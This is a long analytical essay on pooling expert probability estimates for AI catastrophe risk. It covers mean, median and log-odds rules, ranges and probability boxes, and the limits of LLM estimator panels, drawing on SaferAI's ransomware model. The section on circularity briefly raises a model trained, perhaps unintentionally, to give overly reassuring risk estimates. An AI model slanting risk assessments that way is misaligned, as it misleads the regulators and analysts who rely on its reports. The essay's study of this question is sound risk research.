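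This is a serious drawback for scenario models, because modellers decide how finely to divide a risk. The mean avoids it only if each expert's weight is the same for every outcome. Dietrich and List show that weights that vary between events can produce probabilities that don't add up. An analyst therefore can't simply give biologists more weight on accidents and terrorism specialists more weight on attacks.

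### The veto of a zero

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which means odds of zero, reduces the combined estimate to 0% whatever the other experts think. A single answer of 100% raises it to 100%, but if a panel contains both answers, the result is undefined. That would happen with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because Kauk reports that their estimates of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment ran from 0% to 100%.

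Analysts could replace each zero with a small number, but they would have to choose that number themselves. At least one in 20 researchers answered 0%. Replacing those answers with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% would lower the pooled odds by about 30% or more, although no researcher gave either figure. On a panel of five, changing one person's answer to zero lowers the mean by a fifth of the original answer. It changes the median only if the original answer was the middle one or higher.

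### Averaging ranges

Suppose one expert is 90% sure that between 8 and 12 criminal groups will attempt an attack, with a median of 10, and another is 90% sure that between 80 and 120 will, with a median of 100. Quantile averaging gives a 90% range of 44 to 66 and a median of 55, numbers that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead leaves one cluster around 10 and another around 100, so a reader can see the disagreement.

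Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, as *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows, but averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution. That can help when the experts' ranges are too wide, but Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found that they usually aren't. When the averaged quantiles from 49 expert panels are compared with the true answers, a standard test would reject them as inaccurate in 28 panels, and a much more lenient test would reject them in 15.

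The ranges for Righetti's eleven reviewers hide disagreement in a similar way, because they come from the medians of the low and high estimates.

### Pool first or multiply first?

In a chain of steps, the order of the calculation matters as well as the rule. Suppose two experts estimate the chance of success at each of two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
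| Expert 2 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If the analyst averages the experts' estimates for each step first, the chance of passing both steps is 50% × 50%, or 25%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates and then averaging the results gives 41%. The 16-point difference is the covariance between the experts' answers to the two steps, which is positive because the same person gave the higher answer both times. With eight such steps, as in the ransomware model, averaging first would give 0.4% and multiplying first 22%.

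If Expert 1 had said 90% for the first step and 10% for the second, and Expert 2 had said the reverse, pooling first would still give 25%, but multiplying first would give 9%. The results differ because pooling each step separately ignores which estimates came from the same expert.

41% is the better answer here. Suppose each expert is equally likely to be right. A success at the first step would raise Expert 1's chance of being right from 50% to 90%. The chance of success at the second step would then be 82%, so the chance of success at both steps is 50% × 82%, or 41%. Dietrich and List discuss a common objection to the mean, that two events can be independent in every expert's view but linked in the pooled one. The link is reasonable here because it comes from not knowing which expert to believe. Dietrich and List would insist on preserving independence only where it reflects how the events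 are causally connected.

This is why Murray and colleagues' simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so the result is the mean of the experts' complete loss distributions. The method also keeps each attack coherent. An expert who estimates the chance that attackers spread through a network has already pictured how they broke in, so combining that estimate with another expert's estimate for the break-in could describe an attack that neither had in mind.

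For the LLM estimators, Murray and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that takes the mean of five simulated experts' answers to each question. Multiplying those means would correspond to the 25% calculation. The error is probably smaller than for human experts, because the simulated experts disagreed less.

Switching to the geometric mean of odds still leaves the result dependent on the order of pooling and multiplying. In the two-step example, pooling first gives 25% and multiplying first gives 17%. A geometric mean of the probabilities gives 9% in either order, but it assigns 30% to both success and failure at each step. *Aggregating forecasts* notes that rescaling those figures to add up to 100% turns the rule back into the geometric mean of odds.

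### What the AI studies use

The main AI risk studies use either the mean or the median for their headline figures:

| Study | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cyber pilot by Murray and colleagues | Mean for each puzzle, then a fitted curve |
| Nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues | Mean of the experts' distributions |
| MIT's survey of 272 experts | Mean |
| Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey | Median |
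| Righetti's eleven reviewers | Median |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Median for each group |
| GovAI's survey on computer worms | Median |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Median and mean |

In the pilot, the curve gave less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more. These were the hardest, so the curve follows the experts' estimates least closely for the most capable AI.

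Comparing the cyberattack and epidemic estimates in the table is risky because one very worried expert can greatly raise SaferAI's cyberattack figure but can hardly move the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic figure. On the hypothetical epidemic panel, switching from the median to the mean would nearly triple the estimated risk without any expert changing their answer. Readers can compare the mean and median themselves only if researchers publish the individual answers, as SaferAI did for most of the pilot's participants.

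### When one expert gives a warning

The case for the mean is clearest when one expert's view is right and the analyst can't tell whose. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tomorrow, and another says one in a billion. The mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 32,000. Most people would close the bridge, because the first engineer may have seen something the second missed. The mean also suits calculations of expected harm, since doubling a probability doubles the expected number of deaths.

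In the 2023 study of AI sceptics and worried participants, the sceptics ended with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group ended with 20%. If the two groups get equal weight, averaging the probabilities gives 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. A government that thinks one of the groups is basically right, but doesn't know which, should use the 10%.

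A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied with a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the median is 1 in 100 million.

Another reader replied with a case that has the same numbers but supports the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the sequence's length that it must be extremely rare. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

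No formula can distinguish an answer to a misread question from an unusual but well-supported warning when the two numbers are identical. If the panel records the experts' reasons, as the IDEA protocol requires, an analyst can exclude the mistaken answer and still give the warning full weight.

The median is a reasonable choice when nobody has had time to check the experts' reasoning, because it protects the result from one person's typing error or misunderstanding. But it is less stable than the mean when a panel splits into two groups. In the cyber pilot, leaving out one of the experts who answered 60% would have lowered the median to 44%, and leaving out one who answered 33% would have raised it to 57.5%. The mean would have moved less, to 45% in the first case and 52% in the second.

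### When extreme answers carry more information

Another justification for using the geometric mean of odds is that confident experts often know more. Another reader of the essay simulated experts who all follow the same stream of news about an event but stop at different times. The event starts with a 50% chance, and later news tends to push the probability towards 0% or 100%, so an expert with an extreme estimate has probably seen more of the news. In most versions of the simulation, the geometric mean of odds beat the average of the probabilities.

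For rare events, however, the most informative estimate may be the one closest to 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with a sequence of 20 coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives a particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin, although the first gave the more extreme probability. An expert who puts the chance of an epidemic at 3% when the usual estimate is 0.01% may likewise be claiming to know something unusual.

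This difficulty is greater for extremizing, which is based on the idea that experts with separate evidence should become more confident when they combine it. Dietrich and List describe a climate panel whose members each start from a much lower probability and reach 90% using different private information. The group's probability should then be above 90%, because each expert has only part of the evidence.

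The starting point determines the direction. If everyone began at O₀ and has independent evidence, the combined odds are

O₀ × (o₁ / O₀) × (o₂ / O₀) × … × (oₙ / O₀).

Suppose the accepted base rate of some catastrophe is 0.1%, and two experts with independent evidence each arrive at 1%. Each has found evidence that raises the odds about tenfold, so together they should conclude that the risk is about 9%. Ordinary extremizing with a power of 2 would instead lower the pooled 1% to 0.01%, because it treats 50% as the starting point, which is far too high for rare events.

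Combining evidence in this way also requires the experts to have drawn it from different sources. In a Delphi study, experts read the same briefing and discuss one another's reasons, and epidemic forecasters all rely on much the same history. Multiplying their evidence together would count most of it several times.

### The record on resolved forecasts

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested several rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median.

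Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, support the same conclusion. These are the Brier scores for 847 resolved yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
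| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best in both columns, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's score twice as much as changing the rule. Extremizing was less reliable. A power of 2.5 made the score slightly worse when all forecasts counted equally and slightly better when recent ones counted more, while a power of 1.5 helped on a later set of questions. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a power that would have corrected their old forecasts could make their new ones less accurate.

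This record supports the geometric mean of odds for ordinary questions about politics or technology, but it provides very little evidence about catastrophes. The Metaculus forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, whereas four of the five answers on the invented epidemic panel are 1% or lower. The rules' Brier scores would also barely differ on that panel. If the epidemic didn't happen, a forecast of 0.86% would score 0.00007 and one of 0.14% would score 0.000002. That gap is about a hundredth of the difference in the table between the mean and the geometric mean of odds.

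For rare catastrophes, the choice of rule has to depend on why the experts disagree and what the figure is for. SaferAI needs an expected loss, and its experts disagree partly about how criminals operate, so the mean suits its purpose. The median is better for finding out what a typical specialist believes. The geometric mean of odds is hardest to justify for these risks, because very low estimates influence it most, and those are the hardest to check against past outcomes.

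## Should the result be a number, a distribution or a range of probabilities?

A single number is enough to decide one bet. For most other purposes, a risk estimate should come with a distribution or a range, and with the experts' individual answers, because very different sets of answers can have the same average.

### One panel, five reports

Suppose six experts estimate the chance that a new kind of AI-enabled attack will cause losses above three amounts next year:

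| | Over $1 billion | Over $10 billion | Over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Expert 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Expert 4 | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Expert 5 | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Expert 6 | 40% | 12% | 3% |
| **Mean** | **16%** | **5.1%** | **1%** |

Analysts could report these answers in at least five ways:

| Format | Report | What it keeps | What it hides |
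|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 5.1% chance of losses over $10 billion | The figure needed for a single bet | Disagreement, and how large the losses could be |
| Distribution | Mean 5.1%, median 4.2%, middle half of answers from 0.2% to 10% | How widely the answers vary | Whether they form separate groups |
| Exceedance curve | 16% chance of over $1 billion, 5.1% of over $10 billion, 1% of over $100 billion | How the chance falls as losses grow | Disagreement |
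| Order-of-magnitude band | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | The rough size of the average | That four of the six answers lie outside the band |
| Imprecise probability | 0.1% to 12% | The lowest and highest answers | How many experts are near each end |

The exceedance curve adds the most information to the point estimate. Even if every loss barely exceeded the threshold it passed, the expected loss would be about $1.5 billion, two-thirds of it from the 1% chance of a loss above $100 billion. However, the curve has to describe actual losses rather than expected damage, which is what SaferAI's simulation describes.

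The band depends on which figure the analysts use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors compare their reasons and then keep the highest estimate, to avoid understating the risk. If nobody on this panel changed their estimate, the highest would be 12%, which is in the next band up.

### When the average is enough

Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if losses exceed $10 billion next year. Someone who trusts all six experts equally should value it at $5.10, exactly as if every expert had said 5.1%. If wᵢ is the chance that expert i is right and pᵢ is that expert's probability, the chance of winning is

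w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆.

With equal weights, this is the mean, and the spread around it makes no difference to the value of the ticket.

The spread does affect how much new evidence should change the probability. If each expert's number is an estimate of a fixed yearly rate, losses above $10 billion in the first year would make Experts 4 to 6 more credible and raise the probability for the second year to about 10%. Ten years without such a loss would instead lower the next year's probability to 2.7%. If all six experts had said 5.1% and nobody considered any other rate, the probability would stay at 5.1% in both cases.

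*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of updating, starting from expert judgement and revising it with evidence such as the results of a new model evaluation. Modellers who kept only the mean would not know how far the evidence should move it.

The spread also shows how much a decision depends on which experts one believes. If a safeguard would prevent a $10 billion loss and costs $5 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 0.05%, so all six experts would buy it. If it costs $100 million, the chance has to be above 1%. At the mean probability, it is still well worth buying, but three of the six experts would consider it a waste. A trial that could show which group is right might be worth paying for before spending the $100 million.

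### Two camps behind one curve

Three experts on this panel put the chance at 0.3% or less and three put it at 8% or more, so none of them thinks it is close to 5.1%. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as their answers would put about 70% of its probability between 0.3% and 8%, where none of their answers fall. The averaged exceedance curve also runs through the gap between the two groups.

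The average for the hardest puzzle in SaferAI's pilot fell in a similar gap. A plot with one dot per expert would show such a gap immediately and, for panels this small, take up no more space than the curve.

The same problem arises when there are several risk models. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need more than one, and suggest averaging their results as weather forecasters do, with more weight on models that predict better. They add that when models disagree, the disagreement helps identify which assumptions matter most, so analysts should publish the separate results too. But weather forecasters can set their weights using a long record of past forecasts, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

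### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians would not average the experts' answers. They represent a person's uncertain belief with a set of probability functions, called a credal set, instead of a single function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and together represent one person's beliefs.

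An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest values that any committee member gives it, here 0.1% and 12%. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule.

The statistician Peter Walley explained the bounds in terms of betting. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) gives his definition of a lower probability as the most someone would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if the event happens. A person with the panel's range would pay up to 10 cents for the ticket that pays $100 and sell it for $12 or more. At prices in between, they might do neither.

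Someone who starts with a credal set running from 0% to 100% may never narrow it, because evidence that merely favours one side leaves both endpoints unchanged and every value in between still possible. Walley accepted this as the consequence of claiming complete ignorance, but pointed out that people who start with a slightly narrower range can reach useful conclusions.

New information can widen a range. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your probability that it is true is anywhere from 0% to 100%. Someone who knows the answer writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, then covers the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads is now anywhere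 from 0% to 100%. A narrow range therefore doesn't always mean that someone has a lot of evidence.

### A probability box in a two-step chain

A probability box, or p-box, extends the idea of a probability range from a single event to an uncertain quantity. It bounds the quantity's cumulative distribution with two curves, which give the lowest and highest chance that the quantity is at or below each value.

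Suppose three experts say that attackers get through the first step of an attack 20–40%, 30–60% and 50–80% of the time. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the box looks like this:

| Success rate is at most | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1/3 |
| 40% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 60% | 2/3 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, only the first expert's range lies entirely at or below 40%, so the lowest chance is one-third. The second expert's range starts below 40%, so that expert's true value could also be at or below 40%, which makes the highest chance two-thirds.

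The same experts then estimate the second step, assuming that the first succeeded:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20–40% | 30–50% | 6–20% |
| Expert 2 | 30–60% | 40–70% | 12–42% |
| Expert 3 | 50–80% | 50–90% | 25–72% |
| **Outer bounds** | **20–80%** | **30–90%** | **6–72%** |

The outer bounds differ by a factor of four at the first step and three at the second, so they differ by a factor of twelve over the whole chain. Adding more steps soon makes the range very wide. In SaferAI's ransomware model, multiplying the low ends of the eight baseline ranges gives 0.2%, multiplying the most likely values gives 8%, and multiplying the high ends gives 47%.

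A simulation that drew each step's error independently would rarely produce results near either extreme. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume independent parameters, usually without justification, and that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be linked. Bounds can be computed without estimating those links, but they may be too wide to be useful.

They would be even wider if the experts had estimated the second step without assuming success at the first. If nobody knew how the steps were linked, the chance of passing both could be anything from 0% to 80%. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues review methods for cases where such links are partly or wholly unknown.

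Ferson and colleagues call the outer bounds an envelope and recommend it when the analyst is confident that at least one estimate is right but doesn't know which. If all the estimates were reliable, the analyst could keep only the range they share. But here Expert 1's range for the first step ends before Expert 3's begins, so at least one of them is wrong.

They compare enveloping to the police response to a disturbance at Albuquerque's airport, where officers arrested 14 people and released all but one the same day. Arresting everyone any witness accuses is cautious, but it fails if all the witnesses are mistaken. An envelope also gives the vaguest expert the most influence. For example, a fourth expert who answered 1–99% for the first step would set both outer bounds alone.

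### Can anyone make a decision with a range?

Bayesians who insist on precise probabilities object that a range can leave people unable to choose. Suppose the attack would cost exactly $10 billion, its chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 12%, and a government has three options:

| Option | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 million | $1.2 billion |
| Partial safeguard: costs $60 million and halves the chance | $65 million | $660 million |
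| Full safeguard: costs $100 million and removes the risk | $100 million | $100 million |

The cheapest option changes from doing nothing at one end of the range to the full safeguard at the other. Someone who used only the mean of 5.1% would choose the full safeguard.

Defenders of credal sets reply with decision rules designed for them:

- A worst-case rule picks the option with the lowest expected cost under its least favourable probability, which is the full safeguard.
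- The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. It permits doing nothing, which is best below 1%, and the full safeguard, which is best above 1%.
- Walley's more permissive rule excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it throughout the range. It also permits the partial safeguard, which is better than nothing above 1.2% and better than the full safeguard below 0.8%.

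The worst-case rule picks one option, but the most worried expert's estimate determines which. If the full safeguard were the only one available, the rule would justify paying up to $1.2 billion for it, compared with $510 million using the mean. The other two rules may rule out some options but leave several, so the government would need another reason to choose among them.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that ranges lead to irrational choices when decisions come one after another. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and are offered two bets on the same toss. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so you might refuse both, yet accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga claimed that no decision rule for ranges could rule out refusing both.

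That claim was wrong. Chandler (in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) and other philosophers pointed out that one kind of rule does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele showed that this kind of rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. They also think a rule can legitimately merely permit refusing both.

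People's choices often don't fit a single probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies that it is less likely. A probability range of 0 to 2/3 for blue can explain both choices if people dislike unknown odds. This doesn't settle whether they should dislike them, and some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than people usually assume.

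A government facing the three options above has to exercise judgement with either approach. Using the mean amounts to trusting all six experts equally, while using a range requires choosing a decision rule. The range at least shows that the evidence hasn't settled the matter. If a regulator then uses the mean to reach a decision, it can say so and explain the weights.

### False precision and vague words

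Exact figures can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The six experts' answers don't justify distinguishing 5.1% from 5.2%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. It finds no specific guidance on how to present frontier AI estimates usefully while being honest about uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands partly for this reason.

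Rounding to "about 5%" removes the spurious digit but still hides the two camps. Replacing the number with a word hides the disagreement even more. All six experts might agree that the chance of losses over $10 billion is "low", although their probabilities differ by a factor of up to 120. Jackson and colleagues make a related complaint about safety rules that refer to "meaningful uplift" in creating biological weapons, a phrase that identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

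Bands are clearer than words but can still make a large disagreement look small. In Wisakanto and colleagues' ten-level matrix, a loss just over $10 billion is level 5 at Expert 2's probability of 0.2% and level 7 at Expert 6's 12%, although the second probability is 60 times the first.

Everyday comparisons are also easy to get wrong. The framework illustrates the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 with the chance of seven heads in a row, which is 1 in 128 and so falls below the band. It illustrates the next band down with the chance of rolling a double six three times in a row, which is 1 in 46,656 and belongs two bands lower.

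How much precision is useful depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about annual damage but still rank safeguards in the same order, which may be all someone with a fixed budget needs. Lower bounds or rough estimates may be enough for that purpose. Setting or enforcing a limit on acceptable risk may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound, so 12% would matter more than 5.1%.

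Words are most useful for describing the evidence behind a number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) discusses statements of "strength of knowledge", which help decision-makers judge, for instance, whether to gather more data before acting. Even a careful assessment can rest on weak knowledge, so a statement that knowledge is weak doesn't mean the analysts did poor work. For the invented panel, the analysts could state that the experts split into two groups, that no such attack has ever happened, and that a trial might show which group is closer to the truth.

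## Can language models replace the expert panel?

Language models cannot yet replace the expert panel. They can fill in a whole risk model within minutes, and their probability estimates are often close to those of human experts. But estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers can differ widely, and agreement among language models is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Eight weeks or eleven minutes

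The human estimates for SaferAI's ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to the organisation's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. If nine people each made 50 best guesses for each of the nine scenarios, they would make about 4,000 per round. Few people know enough about both cybercrime and AI to do this, and their answers go out of date when AI models become too capable for the tests.

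Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, including its second round, with panels of LLM estimators. Each panel took about 11 minutes. The panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $11, and the one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $76.

### SaferAI's five invented specialists

Murray and colleagues wrote a description, or persona, for each of five invented specialists and gave each persona to a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lorenz and Fritz adapted these personas into a set consisting of a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

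The team prompted each estimator to break the test task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate of AI's effect, consider what that estimate's range implied, and then give a final answer. In early trials, a second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one.

For the ransomware scenario, the LLM estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The LLM estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two quantities were both 70% too low, expected damage would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it should be. In some cases, the human estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times larger than the LLM estimates did.

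The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both groups saw the same baseline and the 100% ceiling limits how far two estimates can differ. An estimator that repeated the baseline might also have come fairly close, especially for weaker AI, so it would be a useful comparison.

The five LLM estimators also disagreed less than the nine humans did, possibly because the personas were too similar. The human estimates of total damage became more uncertain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems, but the LLM estimates showed no such pattern.

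The language models gave some harder tasks lower estimates than easier ones. This is illogical, because the prompt stated that an AI able to solve the harder task could solve all the easier ones too. The models may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or the team may have ranked the tasks wrongly. The experts' estimates rose more steadily with difficulty, perhaps partly because they saw all five tasks together.

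### Predicting test scores

In Lorenz and Fritz's other test, LLM panels estimate a hidden benchmark score from other systems' scores. The true scores are known, so this test can show how accurate the panels are, which a comparison with nine people can't.

Across three benchmarks, the scores estimated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91–0.98 with the true scores. The average error was 4.5–6.1 percentage points, compared with 12–20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores. Memory doesn't explain this accuracy, because when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench scores without seeing the others, the average error was 13–19 points.

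The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals, but a risk simulation needs ranges that work as confidence intervals. If the ranges are too narrow, the final result will look more certain than it is.

Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting harm. One estimator put GPT-4o at around 30% because it seemed weaker than a model that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. This comparison works well when the prompt includes a table of similar systems and the estimator has information about which are better. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

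No such table exists for how many ransomware groups would form if AI could do most of the hacking. On one benchmark, the largest error also came when the hidden system was better than every system in the prompt. Risk modellers face the same problem whenever they ask about AI more capable than any existing AI.

Lorenz and Fritz present the score test as one that any reliable estimator has to pass. An LLM panel could pass it and still be unable to estimate harm, though failing would be a good reason to reject the panel. Seed questions about ransom payments or trials of AI assistance would test the ability to estimate harm more directly.

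### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Lorenz and Fritz traced one large gap between the human and LLM estimates to the wording of a question. The experts read in their worksheet that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. They were then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks.

The human experts estimated the average payment among victims who pay. In both LLM panels, four of the five estimators started from $165,000, which is $550,000 multiplied by a 30% chance of payment. The wording reasonably allows this reading, but the risk model already includes a separate estimate of the chance that a victim pays, so using $165,000 would count refusals twice.

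When Lorenz and Fritz made the question explicit, GPT-5.1's median stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Claude Opus 4.1's median started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that value for the most capable AI.

The $165,000 figure is exactly 70% below $550,000, the same as the largest shortfall SaferAI reported for its own LLM estimators. This could be a coincidence, but the same misreading may explain part of the gap SaferAI found.

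The second round made the problem worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 estimator had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After receiving a summary with a panel mean of $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000 on the grounds that it had been "an outlier on the high side". The misreading was not apparent in the panel's written reasons, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the reasoning that the model had produced before its answers.

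### Similar reasons, different numbers

The estimates for the number of attacks also differed greatly, and ambiguous wording doesn't seem to be the cause. These are the second-round medians for AI that can solve the hardest test tasks, with the totals calculated from them:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
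| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two LLM totals differ by a factor of 19, yet both panels' explanations mentioned the same kinds of limits, such as law enforcement and competition among criminals. The explanations therefore give an analyst little basis for choosing between 27 groups and 175.

SaferAI's LLM estimates of quantities tended to be too low compared with human estimates, while Claude Opus 4.1's were far too high. Analysts therefore can't correct LLM estimates by scaling them all up by the same factor.

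The estimates depend more on the choice of model than on the choice of persona. In the repeated ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points on average, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's earlier malware pilot and found that replacing the five specialist personas with five generic superforecaster personas changed the average estimates by only 2–3 points. SaferAI's five personas are probably closer to one estimator answering five times than to five separate experts.

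Close agreement between a model and human experts can be hard to interpret, because the model may match one group of experts while contradicting another. In the repeated pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5 points from those of Group A, the more worried group, but the two human groups were 16.6 points apart.

### What 241 models answered about extinction

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 AI researcher survey's question about the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment. The mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23. For models released since early March 2026, it was 3.4 points.

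If these were 241 independent measurements, the standard error of the mean would be 4.6 / √241, or 0.3 percentage points. An analyst could report the risk as 10.2%, plus or minus about 0.6 points, which would be remarkably precise for a question on which researchers disagree so widely.

The models aren't independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys of experts. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of cases. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' alignment training. Such an average leaves out the disagreement among the original sources.

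More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could mean that more capable models assess the risk better, but differences in training could produce the same pattern.

### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose N estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair. Averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging

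N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. With a correlation of zero, 30 estimates count as 30. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured the correlation between errors in answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. The correlation was 0.59 between different models, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. It was 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1.

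Teams of 30 copies of the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged.

These models were smaller than the ones risk modellers use, and the exact correlations may not apply to questions about AI harm. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

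Voting among models does not reliably select the right answer when one of them has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Human experts also share evidence and make similar mistakes. But someone who has negotiated with or investigated ransomware gangs may know things that nobody has published. An LLM panel can use that knowledge only if someone puts it in the prompt.

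Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the estimators are the same kind of system as the ones being assessed. SaferAI set its "current" level of AI hacking skill partly from Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score, then used the same model to estimate how much AI at that level would help criminals. A developer could, even unintentionally, train a model to give estimates that are too reassuring. Later models could also be trained on published LLM estimates, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

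### Better uses for an LLM panel

LLM panels are most useful for tasks that don't depend on accurate estimates, such as testing questions before experts spend weeks answering them. An LLM trial of the ransomware worksheet could have exposed the ambiguous ransom question for a few dollars, as long as someone read the LLMs' reasoning.

Language models could also help find the inputs that matter most. In the ransomware scenario, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 6.5 on the number of groups, which changes expected damage by the same factor. Differences of a few percent in the chance of breaking in matter far less. SaferAI could use a trial with language models to decide which of the 50 questions deserve most of the experts' time. It would still need people to look for errors that all the models share.

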